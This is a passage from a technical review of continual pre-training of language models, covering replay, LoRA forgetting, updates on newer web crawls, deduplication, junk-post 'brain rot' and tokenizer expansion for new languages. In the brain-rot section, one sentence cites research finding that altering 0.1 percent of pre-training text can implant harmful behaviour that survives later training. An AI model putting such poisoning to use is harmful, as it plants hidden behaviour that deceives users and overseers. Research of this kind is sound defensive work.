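However, the table does not show that Reptile reduced forgetting. With 25 percent replay, the English loss rose after the English phase by 0.10 without Reptile and by 0.16 with it. The final English loss was still lower with Reptile because the model had learned English better during the English phase. The rise in English loss was larger with Reptile for three of the four model sizes, at both replay shares. Reptile's benefit here seems to come from better training rather than from less forgetting.

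The replay results also need to be read with care, because the published algorithm stores every incoming passage. The replay runs therefore probably reread English during the English phase and trained on more tokens overall. Even so, a third more training would normally bring a much smaller fall than the one from 1.90 to 1.20 nats. The order of the methods is easier to trust than the size of the gaps between them.

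### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$, where $r$ is the rank. The number $a$ scales the correction. At rank 16, the developer trains 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 percent as many. At rank 128, the share is 6 percent. Training needs less memory, but Öncel and colleagues measured no gain in speed, because every token still passes through the whole model.

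Since LoRA can change a matrix in only $r$ directions, it seems natural that it should forget less. The evidence is mixed:

| Study | Model and new text | Rank | Learning, compared with full training | Forgetting, compared with full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues (2024), *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* | Programming and mathematics | Usual low ranks | Less | Less |
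| *Forgetting in Language Models* | 205 million weights, 10 million tokens of mathematics | Set in the released code | Less | More |
| *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* | 160 million weights, invented biographies with replay | 128 | Less in 10 of 12 settings | More in all 12 |
| Öncel and colleagues | 1 and 3 billion weights, 6 billion tokens of newer English web text | 128 and 256 | About the same | About the same |
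| Han and colleagues | 500 million weights, 40 million tokens of Korean | 16 | 27% less | 12% less |

Rank probably explains some of the differences in learning, but it has to be considered relative to the width of the matrices. Rank 16 is about 2 percent of the width of Qwen2.5-0.5B, while rank 128 is 11 percent of the width of Gemma-3-1B. On the dated news questions, the Gemma base model had an average macro-F1 of 0.46. Full training raised it to 0.51, the best rank-128 run to 0.52, and the best rank-32 run to 0.49.

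The pattern is not consistent, because a rank-256 run at a lower learning rate scored only 0.48. On events after the cutoff, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 0.484 to 0.540 with full training, 0.534 at rank 256 and 0.525 at rank 128. "Matches full training" slightly overstates the result for rank 128, which achieved about three-quarters of the gain from full training.

The learning rate matters at least as much. The best Gemma adapter used $3\times10^{-4}$, ten times the best rate for full training, and Han's group used $10^{-3}$. *Forgetting in Language Models* trained every method at $10^{-5}$, which is probably too low for LoRA and could explain why LoRA learned less.

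A low rate does not explain why LoRA forgot more. One possible reason is that LoRA can change the weights in only a few directions, so changes for different new facts have to share them, and a shared change also affects old facts. The biography experiment is consistent with this, although rank 128 is 17 percent of that model's width, so the restriction was not severe. Both studies in which LoRA forgot more used small models and narrow new text. The web update risked much less forgetting because most of its pages came from addresses that earlier crawls had already visited, so an adapter could match full training there without a hard test.

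How much LoRA reduces forgetting also depends on which full-training run it is compared with. In the Korean experiment, LoRA raised the loss on old data by 0.121 nats. This is 12 percent less than the 0.137 nats from full training at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, and 81 percent less than the 0.629 nats from full training at $10^{-4}$, the rate at which Qwen learned Korean best.

LoRA normally leaves the output layer (the head) frozen, which prevents the drift of tokens missing from the new text. When Han's group unfroze the head and kept LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. Unfreezing the head also unfroze the input embeddings, because Qwen uses one table for both, but forgetting still rose 16-fold in a model with separate tables.

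The low rank of the other updates also gives some protection. On TinyLlama at the adapter's learning rate, full training with a frozen head caused 5.13 nats of forgetting, while LoRA caused 0.062. A team that adds tokens for a new language has to train the head, but it can lower the head's learning rate or raise $\epsilon$ there, which removed 91 percent of the forgetting in the Qwen run.

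## Training on newer web crawls

Moving a model's knowledge cutoff forward should be the easiest kind of continual pre-training, because a new crawl resembles the ones the model was already trained on. Two detailed studies seem to disagree about whether it causes forgetting. Li and colleagues found that a model steadily forgets old web text unless the developer replays it. Öncel and colleagues updated released models without replay, and most of them improved even on questions about old events. Most of the disagreement arises because the two groups trained their models for very different lengths of time and measured different things.

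### 113 monthly updates

Li's group sorted 29 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024. To imitate a developer who cannot see the future, they removed duplicates only within each month and skipped a standard quality filter that had been trained on pages from every year. Each model first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then on equal amounts from each of the other 113 months in order. Each full run totaled 220 or 440 billion tokens, so a monthly update had about 1 or 2.9 billion.

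For comparison, the group trained seven models from scratch, about one for every two years of crawl data, each on an even mix of all the months up to that point. Each model used as many training tokens as the 220-billion-token run had used by the same date, so the last used 220 billion and all seven together used 1.16 trillion. Each score in the table is the average gap in loss from the last of these seven models, so lower is better. All the models have 3 billion weights.

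| Training | Total tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, no replay | 220 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |
| Updates, half replay | 220 billion | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| Updates, no replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updates, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Updates, equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
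| Updates, half replay, autoregressive schedule | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Seven retrained models | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay, the models learned each new month best but clearly forgot the older ones after a few years of updates. Doubling the token budget made the forgetting slightly worse. At the larger budget, using half of each update to replay old months removed nearly all of the gap on earlier months.

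Giving every month an equal share of the tokens protected performance on old text a little better but left too few tokens for new text. By the last update, the current month received less than 1 percent of the tokens, or about 26 million. An earlier benchmark for models that match images with text recommended equal shares, but it had about a tenth as many time steps, so the newest data always got a larger share.

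The run with half replay and the autoregressive schedule, which lowers the peak learning rate from month to month, did about as well as the retrained models on earlier months and better on current and later ones. It used 440 billion tokens, while the retrained models used 1.16 trillion, about 2.6 times as many. All 113 updates took about 4,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or roughly three days on the 64 GPUs the group used.

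However, the updated model was trained on twice as many tokens as the largest retrained one. When both were trained on the same number, Li's group still found that the retrained model did better. Nobody trained a model from scratch on 440 billion tokens, so the experiment does not show that updating gives as good a model as retraining on the same total number of tokens.

How many tokens updating saves also depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. Retraining every year would roughly double the 1.16 trillion tokens. A developer who needed only one model, in July 2024, could train it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model used. Updating therefore makes sense for a developer who always needs a current model. The retrained models did worse on the current month partly because they could be up to two years out of date.

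### How much old text, and for which subjects

Li's group also tried other replay shares at the smaller budget. The first two score columns cover general web text. The other four measure how well the models predicted earlier material on particular subjects: accepted answers on the Mathematics and Stack Overflow question sites, and successive releases of the documentation for PyTorch and the older programming library NumPy.

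| Replay share | Web, earlier months | Web, current month | Mathematics | NumPy | Stack Overflow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 |
| 70% | 0.022 | 0.052 | −0.001 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.130 |
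| 90% | 0.022 | 0.066 | −0.007 | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.163 |

On general web text, 10 percent replay removed nearly half of the gap on earlier months and hardly affected learning. Raising replay above 50 percent gained almost nothing. This resembles the German experiment by Ibrahim's group, where the first few percentage points of replay also produced most of the benefit.

Replay consistently improved performance on mathematics and NumPy and reduced it on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. The autoregressive schedule also helped on mathematics and hurt on PyTorch, because the most useful mathematical pages came from crawls before 2016, the year PyTorch was released. Models trained without replay improved on NumPy until about 2016 and then got worse, so replay restored an ability they had lost.

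A developer updating a programming assistant therefore has reason to replay less than half, or only recent years. Li and colleagues recommend about half as a compromise for a general model because it avoids very bad results on any one subject. None of their methods beat retraining on every subject. On NumPy, the seven retrained models scored 0.008 and the best updated model at either budget scored 0.029.

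Parts of the web also go out of date at different speeds. At the larger budget without replay, the average gap on months the model had not yet reached was 0.145 for the whole crawl, 0.099 for news sites and 0.059 for Wikipedia. Model size mattered less than replay. On earlier months, a model with 1 billion weights had a gap of 0.079 without replay and 0.028 with half replay, compared with 0.072 and 0.024 for the 3-billion model.

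### Updating six released models

Öncel and colleagues started from two sizes of OLMo 2, three Llama models and Gemma-3-1B. They took new text from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a program rates as educational. They used only crawl snapshots made after each model's knowledge cutoff, which for most of the models meant March 2024 to June 2025. They made two selections, one of 6 billion tokens with high ratings and one of 40 billion tokens with a lower minimum rating.

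They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated automatically from each day's news. About 25,000 questions concern events before the end of 2023, and nearly 10,000 concern later ones. For each model's best run, the table gives the change in macro-F1, an average that weights each possible answer equally. The last column covers extra questions drawn from pages published after the newest training text.

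| Model | Tokens per parameter in original training | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Events after the newest training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.028 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.049 |
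| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 |

Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average change across all six was +0.043. Repeating the training of two models moved their scores on these questions by up to 0.015, so the changes of +0.02 and −0.01 are close to noise, but the gains of 0.05 and more are well above it.

These are the best of several runs per model, and a poor choice of learning rate could lower a model's score instead of raising it. Averaged over all the news questions, old and new, OLMo2-1B started at 0.45, rose to 0.50 in one run, and fell to 0.44 in another with a higher rate. Llama-3.2-1B started at 0.47 and got worse at all four rates. However, the group also updated three Qwen3 models without searching for a rate, and all three improved by 0.03 to 0.05 on recent events. Qwen's developers do not publish a knowledge cutoff,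 so the researchers had to assume one.

Every model's average score on thirteen general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its starting point, but OLMo2-7B rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on yes/no questions about a passage and fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on common-sense questions.

Behind the averages, the models both gained and lost answers. Öncel's group counted these changes in 191 pairs of results, across different models, learning rates and data selections, and fitted a line:

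$$\text{forgotten} = 0.60 \times \text{acquired} + 0.025$$

Both quantities are shares of the questions. A model that newly answers 20 percent of them correctly can expect to lose correct answers on about 14.5 percent, for a net gain of about 5.5 points. On this line, each extra answer gained comes with about 0.6 of an old answer lost, and an update that acquires less than 6.25 percent loses more than it gains. In 82 percent of the configurations, the model gained more answers than it lost.

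Lucky guesses raise both counts together, so they probably strengthen this link, and the 0.6 may overstate how many facts the model lost.

### How much of the gain is new knowledge?

Some of the evidence suggests that the models learned what happened after their cutoffs. Their advantage over the original models grew with more recent questions and was largest for the OLMo 2 and Gemma models. The models did not simply memorise pages. Only about 1 percent of the questions came from articles in the smaller training set, and gains were similar on a separate set of questions written entirely from training articles.

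But the last column of the table is hard to explain this way. The questions in that column are about pages published after the crawl ended, so the training text could not have included the events they describe, yet the average gain was still 0.028.

An experiment with repeated updates points in the same direction. The group split the new text into three half-year portions and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them one after another. Its score on questions about the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.566 after the first portion, 0.576 after the second and 0.589 after the third. The first two portions covered only 2024, so about 84 percent of the improvement on 2025 events came before the model was trained on any text from 2025.

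Newer background knowledge could explain part of this, since a model that knows who took office in 2024 can make better guesses about 2025. Another part seems to come from how the models answer. On true/false questions about recent events, Gemma-3-1B's macro-F1 rose by 0.11 but its accuracy by only 0.04, which happens when a model stops favouring one of the two answers.

The gains are useful either way, but training on 6 billion tokens of educational pages may not teach a model the year's news, because a filter that favours such pages probably drops most short news reports. A developer who needs a model to know particular events should add text about them and test the model on those facts.

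Forgetting did not accumulate over the three half-year updates. The model scored 0.536 on events from 2020 to 2023 before the first update and 0.535 after the third, and its final scores on newer events were close to those from one pass over all the text. Three rounds are few compared with 113, and they involved only one model.

### Heavily trained models gained less

Öncel and colleagues noticed that the models with the most original training per parameter tended to gain the least. If Llama-3.1-8B is excluded, gains on recent events fall steadily from OLMo2-7B to Llama-3.2-1B. Gains did not follow a similar pattern with total compute in the original run.

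This fits the evidence that long pre-training makes small models harder to update, but six models are too few to establish it. Across all six, the rank correlation is −0.63, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in six. The two OLMo 2 models were trained on the same number of tokens, and the smaller one gained less. The smaller of the two Llama-3.2 models also gained less. Either result could equally reflect model size. All three Llama models are in the lower half of the table for gains, so something else about that family's training could also be responsible.

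Results from one model family are a poor guide to another, so developers should run a short pilot on the checkpoint they plan to update before paying for a large run. The pilot would take little compute. In the two models where Öncel's group tracked progress during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run, or about 2 billion tokens.

### Why the two studies disagree

Overlap between snapshots is one reason. Earlier crawls had already visited 60 to 70 percent of the addresses in the snapshots that Öncel's group used. If each page contributed equally, an update of 6 billion tokens would include around 4 billion from those addresses. These tokens act as replay that the developer doesn't have to arrange.

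The effective replay share is probably below 60 or 70 percent, because some revisited pages have changed and others were never in the original training text, either because a filter removed them or because the developers used only part of the crawl. Öncel's group did not train on new and revisited pages separately, so nobody knows how much forgetting the overlap prevented.

The monthly updates in Li's experiment also had overlapping snapshots, and the models still forgot. One reason may be that each update used at most 2.9 billion of the 100 to 500 billion tokens in its month. Overlap can reduce forgetting only if it repeats text the model has already trained on. Even if a page came back the next year, the model had probably not trained on it the first time. A released model trained on trillions of tokens is much more likely to have done so.

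The updates also differed greatly in size relative to the original training. For the six released models, six billion tokens is 0.04 to 0.3 percent of the original training data. The models in Li's experiment first trained on a single month of web text, and their later training was one to three times as long. They also had to retain what they learned from 2013 pages, which differed in content and format, while the updates to the released models extended their training data by about a year and a half.

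Finally, the groups measured different things. Li and colleagues found severe forgetting when they measured loss on whole web pages, but much less when they tested facts and skills. At the larger budget, half replay cut the gap on earlier months of the crawl from 0.082 to 0.007. On Wikipedia passages that had not changed over time, scored by their proper nouns, it cut the gap only from 0.026 to 0.017. The average over 22 standard tasks was 49.6 without replay and 50.1 with it, and repeated runs differed by about 0.3. If Li's group had reported only facts and benchmarks, their conclusion would have been much closer to that of Öncel's group.

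Forgetting built up even in Li's overlapping crawls, so Öncel and colleagues go too far in concluding that catastrophic forgetting is "a property of disjoint regimes", meaning updates whose text shares nothing with the old. Their results do support making a single small update on recent pages without deliberately replaying old text. For a series of updates over several years, or a model that must still handle old web text, the monthly experiment is the better guide.

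### Better pages or more pages

Öncel's group compared the two selections of FineWeb-Edu and concluded that quality matters more than quantity. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B scored nearly the same on the news questions after training on 40 billion tokens as on 6 billion. OLMo2-1B gained about 0.02 more from the larger selection. Training Gemma on the 6 billion tokens seven times, to match the larger budget, also made almost no difference.

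The experiment shows that more text helped little. It does not show that better text helped, because the larger selection only lowered the minimum rating and so should contain the highly rated pages as well as the weaker ones. The group did not report a test of quality, which would compare 6 billion good tokens with 6 billion ordinary ones. If scores level off after about 2 billion tokens, both selections would be long enough to reach the plateau.

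The low learning rate may also hide a difference, because the model may not change enough for the choice of text to matter. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the 40 billion tokens at a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and its average score on the news questions rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. A developer with a limited budget still has good reason to start with the smaller, filtered selection, because there is only weak evidence that six more portions of the same size would help.

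### Removing repeated pages

Developers normally delete duplicate pages before training. FineWeb's pipeline computes short fingerprints from the five-word sequences in each page, groups pages with similar fingerprints, and keeps one page from each group. It processes each snapshot separately, so the same page can appear again in a later one.

Guilherme Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, got worse models when they removed repeats across all snapshots. According to Öncel and colleagues, the pages that survived had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text than the pages that were removed. Useful pages presumably stay online for years and reappear in many crawls, while much of what appears only once is of poor quality.

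Deduplication can also delete the new facts that an update is meant to teach. If only the prime minister's name changes in a country's Wikipedia article, a near-duplicate filter will match the new version to the old one and drop the new one. Li's group deduplicated only within each month by default, partly for this reason.

They also tested removal across months, using a filter that remembered earlier pages for up to ten months. These are the gaps on earlier material for the 440-billion-token run with half replay:

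| Test | Duplicates removed within each month | Duplicates removed across months |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts that changed | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Wikipedia facts that stayed the same | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Mathematics | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| PyTorch | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| NumPy | 0.029 | 0.085 |

Removing pages repeated across months slightly improved the model's knowledge of Wikipedia facts, presumably because it read a wider range of pages for the same number of tokens. Its performance on NumPy fell by much more. The researchers suspect that there are few pages about such subjects, so removing repeats leaves the model with too few of them. One compromise they did not test is to remove repeats across months from general pages but keep them in code documentation.

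Repetition can still be harmful. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when a selected pool of documents appears repeatedly in pre-training. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating even a small fraction of the data raises the held-out loss, and that the damage does not simply grow with the amount of repetition. Near-copies and reused templates also survive the cleaning of collections such as FineWeb-Edu. Deduplication within a snapshot should catch a template that fills thousands of its pages, which is very different from a page that returns in a few snapshots over several years.

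### Machine-written pages

Recent crawls contain a growing amount of text generated by language models, and neither group separated it from the rest. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), a survey, lists the expected effects of training on such text: a model repeats its own errors, loses less prominent information and uses less varied language. Researchers call the extreme case model collapse.

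Rare material disappears when models train on generated text, because language models usually avoid unlikely words. Suppose an unusual expression makes up 1 percent of a body of human text, and each model writes it half as often as it appeared in its training text. The first model writes it at 0.5 percent, and a second model trained only on that output writes it at 0.25 percent. After ten rounds, the rate is about 0.001 percent.

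Mixing in human text changes this. If machine-written pages make up 30 percent of each new crawl, the share $x$ of the expression (in percent) settles where

$$x = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5\,x$$

which gives about 0.82. The expression becomes rarer but does not disappear. The real web is more complicated, but this suggests that an update on a mixed crawl risks a gradual loss of rare material more than a collapse.

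Developers can limit machine-written text without excluding it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes continual pre-training on English and Indian languages in which the developers give machine translations and rewrites less weight in the main run and leave them out of the best-quality portion. They also remove exact copies, then near-copies, and then score every Indian-language document on measures such as repetition, the density of web addresses and how well a small language model predicts the text. Treating machine-written text differently requires knowing which documents a machine produced, which developers usually don't know for a fresh crawl.

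### Junk posts and "brain rot"

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of four models on posts from X, formerly Twitter. The junk set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with none. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, and the models were trained on them for three passes. Because the models were already assistants, the researchers then trained them again on 5,000 instructions, and did the same to the original models for a fair comparison.

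These are the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. The first test consists of school science questions, and the model can write out its reasoning before answering. In the second, the model must find or combine information in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

| Posts in the update | Science questions | Information in a long text |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
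| Control posts only | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| Junk posts only | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The damage grew with the share of junk. The damage was smaller in the other models. Qwen3 4B, for example, scored 90.3 on the science questions after training on the control posts and 86.4 after training on the junk. Junk under a second definition, based on GPT-4o-mini's judgment of each post's content, had weaker effects. Training on a mixture that was 80 percent junk by this definition led to science scores as good as training on the control posts alone.

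The junk-trained model gave 84 percent of its wrong answers on the science questions without working through the problem at all. The simplest explanation, that a model trained on very short texts learns to write very short texts, can be at most part of the cause. Scores dropped 16.6 points when Xing's group selected posts by popularity alone, compared with 10 points when they selected by length alone. Popular posts were also angrier and more negative, but the researchers treat this only as a possible cause. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the control posts contained more duplicates than the junk.

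Xing and colleagues call the decline lasting. After training on 50,000 instructions, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk, the model still scored 17 points below the original on the science questions. Clean web text helped less, although they used at most 2.4 million tokens of it. Both amounts are small, so an ordinary-sized update could still repair the damage.

The damage depended heavily on the learning rate. At a peak of $10^{-4}$, the score on long texts fell to 11.6 after junk and to 40.3 after the control posts, so training at this rate did harm whatever the posts contained. At $10^{-6}$, the scores were 87.6 after junk and 91.9 after the control. Much of the reported effect therefore depends on training an assistant at a high learning rate on only social media posts. Still, junk did more harm than the control at every rate.

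Ordinary web updates are much larger, and posts like these would be a tiny part of them. Even the smallest update that Öncel's group ran had about 1,600 times as many tokens, drawn from filtered pages. When 20 percent of its training data was junk, Llama 3 8B did practically as well as it did on control posts alone. The experiment is a good reason to filter out short viral posts, which has little downside, but it is a poor basis for predicting harm from a normal crawl. Deliberate manipulation may deserve more attention. Xing and colleagues cite work by Yiming Zhang and others, who found that altering 0.1 percent of pre-training text could implant harmful behaviour that survived later training.

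A follow-up, *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), tested whether a program could find the good text in a similar mixture. It started with 50,000 samples, 90 percent of them junk, and used a method called RISE to choose 5,000 for training. Of the chosen samples, 87.6 percent were good, compared with 65.1 percent for a rival method, TrackStar. Training on the cleaner selection gave 2.8 times lower perplexity on good text. This supports filtering but does not replicate the original finding, because the study did not test whether popular short posts do harm that other poor text does not.

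## Adding a language

A newer web crawl consists almost entirely of words the model has already been trained on, but a new language contains many that are unfamiliar. The difficulty starts before training, because the tokeniser may split the new language into so many tokens that every later step takes more compute. The developer then has to decide how much text to train on and what to mix with it.

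### Why a vocabulary built for English splits other scripts

Most developers build their tokenisers with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from the single bytes in which computers store text. It merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. When the sample is mostly English, most of the new tokens are English words and parts of words. Computers normally store a Thai or Hindi character as three bytes, so a tokeniser trained on little Thai can need two or three tokens for a single character.

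Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, measured how a tokeniser's vocabulary affects token counts at Liquid AI, which makes compact models for phones and laptops. The company's tokeniser had about 65,000 entries, learned mostly from English, program code and seven other languages. When they enlarged it to 128,000 entries using a more multilingual sample, the same Thai text took 4.0 times fewer tokens, Bengali 3.4 times, Vietnamese 2.6 times and Hindi 2.4 times. Token counts for English and German barely changed. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, so script alone does not explain the differences. A language's text also takes more tokens when the original sample contained little of that language.

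Splitting a language's text into more tokens slows the model down for users of that language, because a model writes one token at a time. A token budget also covers less text. A billion Thai tokens under the old Liquid tokeniser hold only as much text as 250 million under the new one.

The average loss per token also can't be compared before and after a vocabulary change. For example, a passage might take 400 tokens at an average loss of 0.9 nats with the old vocabulary, or 360 nats in total, and 100 tokens at 3.2 nats with the new one, or 320 in total. The loss per token more than triples even though the model predicts the passage better. Developers should instead compare the total loss on the same text, or the loss per character.

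### Adding tokens to a trained model

The simplest way to extend a vocabulary is to train a separate tokeniser on the new language and add whichever of its tokens the old one lacks. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) calls this the naive approach and proposes continuing the old tokeniser's own training instead. The program cuts text in the new language with the existing vocabulary, counts the neighbouring pairs and keeps merging. Smith's group used the same idea. Because every merge builds on existing tokens, each new token corresponds exactly to a sequence of old ones. That gives a natural starting value for its embedding:

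$$E_{\text{new}}[t] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_{\text{old}}[t_i]$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are the old tokens that together spell the new token $t$. Of the old tokeniser's 64,400 entries, 63,151 carried over as single tokens and kept their embeddings unchanged.

The model still has to learn what the new tokens mean. Smith's group started from a mixture-of-experts model that had already trained on 35 trillion tokens. It has 8.3 billion weights and uses about 1.5 billion of them for each token. The group first trained only the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens, mostly in the poorly covered languages, and then the whole model on 400 billion tokens from a balanced mix of languages. The language columns below give accuracy on Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

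| Stage | Average of eight general tests | Vietnamese | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old vocabulary | 44.7 | 35.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 |
| New vocabulary, no training | 38.9 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 53.8 |
| After training the new embeddings | 43.7 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 56.6 |
| After training the whole model | 48.3 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 57.2 |

Changing the vocabulary alone did considerable damage, and training the new embeddings repaired most of it. The cause of the final gains is less clear, because the whole model also trained on 400 billion more tokens, and no comparison run used the old vocabulary with the same text.

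Two variants failed in ways that standard tests would have missed. In one, Smith's group trained all the embeddings in the first stage, including those copied from the old vocabulary, while the rest of the model stayed frozen. Accuracy on the English MMLU stayed at 61.3 percent, but the score on a programming test fell from 43.9 to 1.8, and the model got stuck repeating itself in most of its answers. This resembles the drift of missing words described earlier, since the training text contained relatively little English, but the group did not isolate the cause.

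In the other variant, the second-stage text was mostly English. MMLU was again unaffected, but the score on a test of written mathematics solutions fell to 27.0 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for the balanced mix. This is odd, since the test was also in English. A developer who extends a vocabulary should test the model on long written answers before trusting its multiple-choice scores.

The larger vocabulary also permanently slows generation, because the model must compute a score for every entry each time it generates a token. On a laptop and a phone, the Liquid model generated tokens 7 to 10 percent more slowly. Smith's group estimates that it still generates Thai about 3.7 times faster per character and Hindi 2.2 times faster, while English slows by 6 to 9 percent. With 256,000 entries, generation on the phone would be 37 percent slower, so a language would need 1.6 times fewer tokens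 to be generated as fast as before. In a large model on a server, the output layer is a tiny part of the whole, so the slowdown hardly matters.

### How much training an English model saves

Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, ran the first scaling study of adding a language through continual pre-training. They trained English models in 40 sizes, up to 5.5 billion parameters, and then continued training each one on Chinese. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on Chinese from scratch. Every run used 20 tokens per parameter, and all the models shared one tokeniser built from text in both languages, so the vocabulary did not need extending.

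The continued models reached any given Chinese loss with 25 to 50 percent less training than models trained from scratch. At the largest size, the continued model needed 70 billion tokens to reach the loss that took 110 billion from scratch, a saving of 36 percent. The percentage saved shrank as training went on. Zheng's group also continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter English model separately on French, Russian and Chinese. All three beat models trained from scratch on tests in their own language, and French, the closest to English, benefited most.

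These savings exclude the tokens used to train the English model. The largest English model was trained on 110 billion English tokens, so a developer starting from scratch would use 110 billion tokens to save 40 billion.

Without replay, the English loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 2.40 to 3.68 nats. With replay, it rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Zheng's group tried English shares from 1 to 80 percent and recommends 10 to 30 percent. In Ibrahim's German update, the old loss ended above its starting value even with 25 percent replay, likely because the starting model had trained for much longer relative to its size. It had seen about 740 tokens per parameter and had little left to learn from more of the same text, whereas a model at 20 tokens per parameter is still improving quickly at English, so replay also serves as ordinary further training. Released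 models are much closer to Ibrahim's case.

After the same amount of Chinese text, the models reached the same Chinese loss whatever share of the training data was replayed English. The English tokens are therefore needed in addition to the Chinese tokens. If the 70 billion Chinese tokens make up 70 percent of the run, the run needs 100 billion tokens in total, not much less than the 110 billion for a Chinese model from scratch. However, the resulting model also keeps its English.

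#### A loss formula to use with care

Zheng's group fitted the Chinese loss with the usual formula for training from scratch plus one change, a factor for model size in the data term:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta'}N^{\gamma}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of Chinese tokens. When $\gamma$ is positive, a larger model needs less Chinese text to reach the same loss, presumably because it transfers more from English. For training from scratch, $\gamma$ was close to zero.

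The constants as printed do not reproduce the result. For both kinds of training $E = 1.55$, $A = 420$ and $\alpha = 0.40$. For training from scratch the data term has the constant 719.5 and the exponent 0.30, and for continued training $B' = 433.3$, $\beta' = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 0.08$. With 5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, this gives

$$L_{\text{scratch}} = 1.55 + 0.06 + 0.36 = 1.97, \qquad L_{\text{continued}} = 1.55 + 0.06 + 0.46 = 2.07$$

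so the continued model appears worse, which contradicts the measurements. Rounding is enough to explain it. An exponent printed as 0.20 could be anything from 0.195 to 0.205, and at 100 billion tokens that difference alone changes the data term by about 13 percent in either direction. A developer planning a budget should use the measured pair, 70 billion against 110 billion, and not the formula.

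The paper also advises that, for a fixed amount of computing, continued training favours a larger model and less data. This advice needs the same caution. For $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, the paper's equations recommend about 580 million parameters and 290 billion tokens, or 500 tokens per parameter, which is 25 times as many as in any run in the study. Zheng's group points out that the larger models had also seen more English, which could explain some of the preference for larger models.

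### Which languages help each other

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied many more languages, with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. Most of the runs started from scratch, so the results describe how languages interact more than how a finished model reacts to a new one. Their formula replaces the token count with an effective amount of data:

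$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_{\text{target}}) + \sum_i \tau_i\,S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

Each $\tau$ measures how much a token of another language helps the target language. If $\tau$ were 0.1 from French to Spanish, 10 billion French tokens would help Spanish as much as 1 billion Spanish tokens. The function $S$ discounts repeated text. On language mixtures not used for fitting, the formula accounted for 82 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 61 percent for the standard formula, which lacks these terms.

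Longpre's group trained 2-billion-parameter models on equal parts of two languages to see which languages help which. They counted how many tokens a bilingual model needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the second language doesn't help, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, so any lower number is a gain. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training results.

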